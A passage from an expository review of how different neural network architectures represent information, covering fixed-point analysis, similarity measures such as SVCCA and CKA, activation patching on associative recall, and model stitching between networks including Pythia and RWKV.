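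In one task, three input channels occasionally carry a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network has to output the latest pulse on each, so it must store one of $2^3 = 8$ combinations. The typical solution had eight stable fixed points, one per combination, near the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and from these the network's state moved to one of the corners.

The study compared the networks in two ways. SVCCA, applied to the hidden states, grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function (tanh or ReLU). The second comparison used a graph of each network's fixed points, with the probability that the state would move from one to another after a small push. These graphs were very similar across all four architectures. The two results are compatible because the graphs leave out the exact paths the states take between fixed points, whereas SVCCA is sensitive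 to those paths.

In another task, the networks added up one of two noisy signals, and a cue indicated which one. All the architectures used an approximate line attractor, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found in recurrent sentiment models. The simple RNN kept the total in a single direction, while the gated networks spread it over several. The arrangement of fixed points depended on the activation function but not strongly on the architecture.

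The researchers also used this task to compare trained networks with untrained ones. In one example, a trained tanh network had a higher SVCCA similarity to two untrained networks than to a trained ReLU network. The choice of activation function can therefore affect a similarity score more than training does. Kim's CNN filters use ReLU and a standard LSTM uses tanh, so some of the difference between CNNs and LSTMs could come from the activation function alone. A CNN trained with tanh would be a useful control.

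Networks also group by architecture when compared using methods other than SVCCA and CKA. *A Comparative Empirical Study of Relative Embedding Alignment* (Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that forecast dynamical systems, some of them chaotic. Its method describes each input relative to a set of reference inputs, which removes differences due to rotation and scale. Simple feed-forward networks aligned with one another, as did RNNs.

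### Adding a convolutional network

None of these experiments included a purely convolutional network. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 contain convolutions over four tokens, but they carry most information forward through a recurrent state. When Jiang removed such a convolution from Mamba, accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on the rearrangement task and 6.8 on parity, but did not change significantly on bracket depth.

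Some of the tests would not suit a CNN. It has no running state, so it has no fixed points to compare with an RNN's. It can compute parity only if its receptive field covers the whole sequence. To cover Jiang's 40 training symbols, a CNN with width-3 filters would need 20 ordinary layers, or five layers if the filter spacing doubled from each layer to the next. The five-layer version would cover 63 symbols, so it could not compute parity at the end of Jiang's longest test sequences, which have 120. Failing there would not be evidence about the features it had learned.

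The hidden-machine experiments would be easier to extend. Shai and colleagues mostly used sequences of eight tokens, which four convolutional layers of width 3 cover completely. So a CNN could, in principle, compute the same beliefs as an RNN, and any difference in the number of dimensions they used would be informative. Numbers are also promising. The Transformer learned a good deal about last digits from separate windows of eight tokens, so a short receptive field need not prevent a CNN from doing the same.

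### From small tasks to large text models

A small network trained on one task may have more freedom than a language model in how it represents its input. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, training on two tasks instead of one substantially raised CKA between models, even when the models had no task in common. It also made networks with different seeds more alike. The effect levelled off at two or three tasks. Experiments with a single task may therefore understate how similar large text models become.

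Whether models learn the same structure may depend on how tightly the training data constrain the solution. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers on addition alone, using two optimisers. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so took up several tokens, each output token required a sum modulo 1,000, and both optimisers led to the same periodic structure. When every number fitted into one token, the structure varied with the optimiser and the seed. Ordinary text constrains some features tightly and others loosely, and a synthetic task can't show which ones.

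Synthetic tasks could also make networks seem more alike than they would be on text. Brackets and hidden machines have one structure to find, which the researchers already know. A language model learns a very large number of features, most of which have no formula that predicts their geometry. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that factoring extends to larger models, but their experiments don't test this. The number result has more direct support in larger models, since Fu and colleagues found that last digits were almost perfectly readable in published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

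Large models can also be similar in some layers and not in others. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA between language models of 0.875 for representations before a decision and 0.274 for those after it. A two-layer network can show little of this variation between layers, so a single score from a small model may not apply to any particular part of a large one.

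## Evidence from interventions on activations

Two networks can have matching features but use them differently. Suppose a CNN and an LSTM each have a unit that equals 1 when a sentence contains a negation and 0 otherwise. In the LSTM, this unit lowers the sentiment score by 2. In the CNN, the last layer gives the unit a weight of zero, and a different filter, which detects "not good", lowers the score. The two units have a correlation of 1, and a probe can read negation equally well from both, so neither measure reveals the difference. Setting the units to 0 does reveal it, because on "the film was not good" this raises the LSTM's score by 2 and doesn't change the CNN's.

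Setting a unit to zero can create a combination of activations that no real sentence would produce. *Activation swapping*, also known as an interchange intervention or activation patching, partly avoids this problem by using values from another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and saves the activations at one place. They then run it on a base input, replace the activations at that place with the saved ones, and let the later layers run as usual. If the output moves towards the output for the source, the network uses some of the information in those activations.

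### Associative recall in seven designs

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used activation swapping to compare a Transformer with six other designs. Mamba and H3 are state-space models, and DeltaNet is a recurrent design with linear state updates. Hyena uses convolutions that span the whole input, BaseConv is a simpler convolutional model, and Based combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention.

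The task was *associative recall*. The model reads pairs of keys and values, followed by one of the keys again, and has to give the value that belongs to it:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The answer is 3 because 3 followed the earlier C. In the experiments, each input had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values.

One solution is *induction*, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. A two-layer network can do this. The first layer copies information about each key to the value after it, so the vector at "3" also records that C came before it. At the final C (the query), the second layer finds a position with that record and copies its value. Another solution is *direct retrieval*, in which a single layer moves the answer directly to the query.

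To tell these apart, Arora and colleagues replaced the earlier C with another key, so that nothing in the input connected C with 3. They then took one of the vectors passed from the first layer to the second and restored its value from the intact input. If restoring the vector at "3" brings back the correct answer, the first layer must have stored the association there, as in induction. If restoring the vector at the query brings it back, the first layer had already retrieved the answer.

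The table gives the probability, in per cent, that two-layer models with 256 units assigned to the correct answer.

| Model | Intact input | Key replaced | Vector restored at the value | Vector restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
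| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The Transformer and Based stored the association at the value, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena had retrieved the answer by the end of the first layer. Mamba's accuracy of 91.25% was close to the Transformer's 100%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Results from one-layer versions confirmed the difference, as Mamba's accuracy rose to 96.25%, but the Transformer and Based, which need a layer for each step, failed to learn the task.

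The mechanism also differed between models of the same design. A Mamba with 32 units recovered when Arora and colleagues restored the vector at the key, so its second layer did the retrieval.

### Induction through Mamba's short convolutions

Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with its short convolution narrowed from the usual four tokens or removed. The model could still learn associative recall with a width of two or three, but not with a width of one, which covers only the current token, or with no convolution.

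Arora and colleagues then swapped activations inside the layers, at the output of the short convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task at least partly, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the *next* key. In the example, the next key after C is F, where the convolution's window covers C, 3 and F. The recurrence then carried the association to the query. They concluded that Mamba does perform induction, using a convolution for the first step and a recurrence for the second. They had missed this in their earlier test because both steps take place within one layer. The result also fits the one-token delay that Wang and colleagues found in a Mamba trained on ordinary text.

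Whether Mamba and the Transformer share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. Both associate a key with its value and later retrieve the value, but they use different components, different numbers of layers and different positions.

The mechanism a model learns also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues devised *Associative Treecall*, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. A similar problem in English would be completing "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba did at least as well as every other design at this task, still mostly by direct retrieval. Without its short convolutions, it learned the task, scoring 93.4%, and restoring the vector at the value now brought back most of its performance. This suggests that the same recurrence had learned two-layer induction, much like the Transformer's.

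BaseConv, which had failed at associative recall, scored 89.7% on Associative Treecall and also relied mainly on induction. But this task had a vocabulary of only 20 symbols, and some pairings were more likely than others, so a model could partly memorise them. BaseConv hardly generalised to pairings that Arora and colleagues had kept out of training. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that convolutional models learn the same general procedure as the others.

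### Stitching one network to another

Activation swapping within each network shows where it uses information, but not whether another network could use the same activations. *Stitching* tests this by feeding one network's activations into the later layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of it in 2015, and most work since has used image networks. If $f_{\le i}$ stands for the layers of the source network up to layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the layers of the receiver after layer $j$, the stitched network is

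$$h = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$$

The researcher freezes both networks and trains only the map $T$. For example, networks A and C from the first table of film sentences differ by a rotation of 45 degrees. C represents "the film was not good" as (1.4, 0). Feeding that vector directly into A's later layers would give them a mixture of features they had never received. A map that reverses the rotation turns the vector into (1, 1), which is A's own vector for the sentence, so A's later layers work normally.

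*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) measures the result by the *stitching penalty*, the stitched network's error rate minus the receiver's. If an LSTM misclassifies 15% of reviews and the network formed by stitching a CNN into it misclassifies 18%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. In that study, image networks that differed only in their random seed could be stitched at every layer with a small penalty.

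The stitching map must not solve the task itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires that the map be flexible enough for non-trivial mappings without making the stitched network more capable than its two parts. Researchers therefore often use a linear map. They can also use an untrained network as the source to see how well the map and the receiver perform without learned features from the source.

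Results also depend on how the map $T$ is trained. *Task loss matching* adjusts $T$ until the receiver gives the right answers, whatever vectors $T$ produces. *Direct matching* trains $T$ to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same inputs, without using the answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours direct matching, because a map trained on the task can make distant layers look similar by producing vectors unlike any the receiver normally gets. This may explain an earlier result in *Model Stitching* (2023), where Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues stitched a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suggested that the map had found a representation that worked but differed from the one the receiver normally gets.

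### Successful stitches between unrelated networks

A stitched network can perform well even if the two layers encode entirely different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, demonstrated this with pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise only the colour and another only the digit, then trained the map on pictures in which a given digit always had the same background colour. When they stitched the colour network into the digit network, the result did better than the digit network alone at every layer they tried.

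The digits were still visible in those pictures, so the colour network might have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images and a receiver trained on grey digits. The map learned to turn each colour into one of the ten digit classes, with 100% accuracy at every layer. They also replaced the source network with ten random vectors, making thousands of noisy copies of each and stitching these into a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest insertion points, 96.59% at the next and 100% after that.

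Their explanation is that stitching needs only well-separated clusters. If all inputs of one class lie close together, a linear map can move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label, however the cluster was formed. Accuracy fell when they spread out the noise around each random vector.

The last two demonstrations trained the map on a different task from the receiver's, which ordinary stitching doesn't do. The colour and digit experiment is closer to normal use, and a similar problem could easily arise with text. Suppose every favourable review in a dataset ends with an exclamation mark. A CNN that detects only the mark would stitch well into an LSTM that had learned words of praise, as long as the test reviews followed the same pattern.

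A failed stitch is hard to interpret too, because a suitable map may exist that training didn't find. According to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), kernel alignment, a measure related to CKA, gives an upper bound on the error after stitching. Strong alignment therefore implies that stitching can work, but the converse doesn't hold.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* replies to Smith and colleagues that the fault lies with the standard form of the method, which does not account for each network's *invariances*, the changes to the input that leave it unaffected. The colour network is invariant to the digit, and the digit network is invariant to the colour. One could expose this difference by changing only the digit and checking whether the stitched network still responds as the receiver would. For text, that would mean testing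 on favourable reviews without exclamation marks and unfavourable ones with them.

The objection is also more serious when the receiver has fewer possible outputs. Ten clusters are enough for a receiver with ten labels, and two would be enough for a sentiment classifier. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so a map into it must preserve much finer distinctions.

### Swaps in both directions

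Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, developed a stricter test that swaps only part of a vector and has to work in both directions. Each network gets its own matrix $\mathbf{Q}$, which rotates and scales its activations so that the information relevant to behaviour falls into a few coordinates. If $\mathbf{M}$ selects those coordinates and the networks have equal widths, the new vector for the first network is

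$$\mathbf{h}_1' = \mathbf{Q}_1^{-1}\left[(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{M})\,\mathbf{Q}_1\mathbf{h}_1 + \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{Q}_2\mathbf{h}_2\right]$$

The selected coordinates come from the second network and the rest stay unchanged. Training also includes swaps between two inputs of the same network, which encourages the method to select only coordinates that affect behaviour.

In one of Grant's tasks, a model sees 1 to 20 objects and then a trigger, after which it has to produce one response per object. The GRUs and two-layer Transformers learned it almost perfectly. Swapping hidden states between GRUs with different seeds transferred the count, but swapping them between a GRU and a Transformer did not, although CKA and RSA suggested considerable similarity. Grant attributes this to a difference that earlier work had found. The GRU carries the count from step to step, while the Transformer counts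 again from the input at each step, so changing its hidden state at one step doesn't affect later steps.

Grant also compared the two-way test with ordinary stitching on pairs of GRUs. The two-way test needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, whereas stitching transferred it almost perfectly with a rank-two map. A stitch replaces the receiver's entire vector, so the map only has to produce one vector that works for each behaviour. The map can also use information that has no effect in the source network, which is another reason successful stitching may overstate similarity.

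### A Transformer joined to a recurrent language model

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, stitched together two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, the Transformer Pythia and the recurrent model RWKV. To make the task as easy as possible, they chose versions with the same tokeniser, 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer, both trained on the same large text collection before further training on instructions.

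A single adapter served all the layers. For each model, an encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a vector $\mathbf{z}$ in a shared space, and a decoder $D$ turns this back into activations. With $A$ for RWKV and $B$ for Pythia, the adapter's training minimised

$$\|D_A(\mathbf{z}_A + \boldsymbol{\xi}_A) - \mathbf{x}_A\|^2 + \|D_B(\mathbf{z}_B + \boldsymbol{\xi}_B) - \mathbf{x}_B\|^2 + \|\mathbf{z}_A - \mathbf{z}_B\|^2$$

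where $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise. The first two terms make each model's activations recoverable, and the third brings the two models' vectors for the same token together. The noise discourages a trivial solution in which every token gets nearly the same vector. To cross from RWKV to Pythia, one applies RWKV's encoder and then Pythia's decoder. Neither the correct answers nor the receiving model's output played any part in training.

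The main test was accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Configuration | ARC-Easy (%) | SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| RWKV alone | 61.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 layers of Pythia, then 27 of RWKV | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| 17 layers of Pythia, then 15 of RWKV | 57.5 | 68.0 |
| 5 layers of RWKV, then 27 of Pythia | 59.6 | 70.9 |
| 17 layers of RWKV, then 15 of Pythia | 48.6 | 54.5 |
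| Pythia, with the adapter after layer 17 | 57.4 | 71.1 |
| RWKV, with the adapter after layer 17 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
| First 5 layers of Pythia, then straight to the output | 26.8 | 30.5 |

The last three rows are controls. The adapter loses information even when it returns a model's activations to the same model, so the fair control for a stitched model is its receiving model with the adapter in place. Compared with that control, stitching RWKV into Pythia after layer 17 lowered scores by another 9 points on ARC-Easy and 17 on SciQ. In the other direction, the stitched model did better than the control. Kotama and colleagues caution that the source models also differ in ability, so these gaps don't measure conversion error alone.

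The control that skips the remaining layers shows that the receiver contributes a lot. The combination of 5 Pythia layers and 27 RWKV layers is less impressive than its score suggests, because it is mostly RWKV, which does about as well alone. The versions that switch models halfway are more informative.

The adapter also predicted individual activations. It explained 56% of the variance in Pythia's activations when given RWKV's, and 71% when given Pythia's own. For RWKV's activations, the figures were 59% when given Pythia's and 70% when given RWKV's own. When Kotama and colleagues paired tokens at random, the adapter did worse than always guessing the average. They did not train an adapter between two models of the same family, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from architecture and how much from separate training.

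CKA between layers with the same number averaged only 0.05, even though the models could partly work together after a learned conversion. A low score on a measure that ignores only differences in rotation and scaling therefore doesn't rule out a usable correspondence.

Transfer failed most clearly on new kinds of text. On Wikipedia articles, RWKV alone had a perplexity of 11.3 and Pythia alone had 16.2, but 5 layers of Pythia followed by RWKV had 45.0, and the reverse had 93.9. The adapter had learned only from short instructions and responses. A simple linear map fitted to the Wikipedia text reduced the perplexity of 45.0 to 21.7, so some of the failure came from the adapter's training rather than from a lack of correspondence between the models.

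Kotama and colleagues also consider whether Smith and colleagues' objection applies to their result. They point out that their adapter was never trained on the task, and that a linear map alone explained about half of the variance in the other model's activations on new text. This makes it unlikely that the adapter's own capacity produced the whole correspondence. Kotama and colleagues acknowledge that the shared information could concern vocabulary, position or syntax as well as meaning.

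### Transfer between other language models

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested four models from different companies. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process text from left to right, while FLAN-T5's encoder reads it in both directions. All four are Transformers, so "architecture" here refers to a narrower difference than that between a CNN and an RNN.

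One researcher trained a small network to convert one model's middle-layer vector for a question into another model's vector for the same question. A conversion succeeded if, among the target model's vectors for 20 test questions, the one closest to the converted vector was for the original question. Conversions between the three left-to-right models succeeded 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and 5% to 15% for an untrained converter. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the success rate was 5%, the same as chance.

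He then inserted the converted vector into the target model while it was processing a neutral prompt and let it write 25 tokens. He mainly measured whether the target model's representation of the resulting text was closest to the original question. As a control, he inserted the vector for a different question.

| Transfer | Correct vector inserted | Wrong vector inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0.0% |
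| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The conversion from Qwen2 to Mistral was the most accurate, yet inserting its output had no measurable effect, so a conversion's accuracy didn't predict whether its output would work when inserted. Even the transfer to Phi-3 seems to have preserved the general topic more than the question. For example, a vector for a question about the wheels of a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals.

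The positive result is 7 successes in 30 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.047. The trials were ten questions run with three random seeds each. Trials of the same question are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value indicates. Independent replication is especially desirable because Cárdenas Piepereit is the only author, and AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the text under his direction.

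### Interventions on a CNN and an LSTM

All of these tests could include a CNN and an LSTM, but Arora and colleagues didn't test an LSTM, and Grant didn't test a CNN. Swapping activations within each network would be easiest, because it doesn't require a map between the two networks. The test would use the same pairs of inputs for both networks, with each pair differing in one word, such as "the film was very good" and "the film was not good".

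The choice of what to swap needs care. Replacing the LSTM's whole state and memory after "not" would prove little. Since the rest of the sentence is the same, the network would simply continue as it does for the source sentence. The researcher should swap a single unit, or a direction that a probe has found, and measure its share of the total effect:

$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{swapped}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

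If the sentiment score $s$ is 2 for the base sentence, −1 for the source and 0.5 after the swap, the share is 0.5. Dividing by the total difference makes the share comparable between networks whose scores have different scales. In a max-pooled CNN, it is safer to swap a filter's value after pooling. Before pooling, a swap at one position may have no effect just because another part of a long review gives the same filter a higher value.

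Stitching would be most informative for networks with many possible outputs, because a map can easily get the right label from a two-class sentiment classifier. The LSTM and gated CNN language models of Peters and colleagues would be suitable. One could feed the output of a convolutional layer, word by word, into the LSTM's next layer, and also stitch in the opposite direction. The two results could differ, because the LSTM layer can still gather information from distant words that the CNN's vectors lack, while the LSTM's vectors would give the CNN's upper layers information from outside their usual window.

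As before, the two networks need to match in training text, tokeniser, width and skill. Stitching together two CNNs that differ only in random seed, and two LSTMs likewise, would provide baselines. The researcher should also test an untrained source network and a different kind of text. Giving both networks identical inputs can favour one of them. Arora and colleagues accidentally added position markers to all their models. The Transformer needed them for associative recall, but the state-space models generally did worse with them.

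Grant's two-way test would require a CNN whose output can depend on the whole sequence. With 20 objects, the counting task takes up to 43 tokens, so the CNN would need 21 ordinary layers of width 3, or five if the filter spacing doubles at each layer. Like the Transformer, it would have to recompute the count at every position, so swapping its vector at a single position might fail even if it represented the count the same way the LSTM does. Grant's method also allows swaps at every position up to a chosen point. Comparing these with single-position swaps could help distinguish differences in how the networks represent the count from differences in how they carry it forward.
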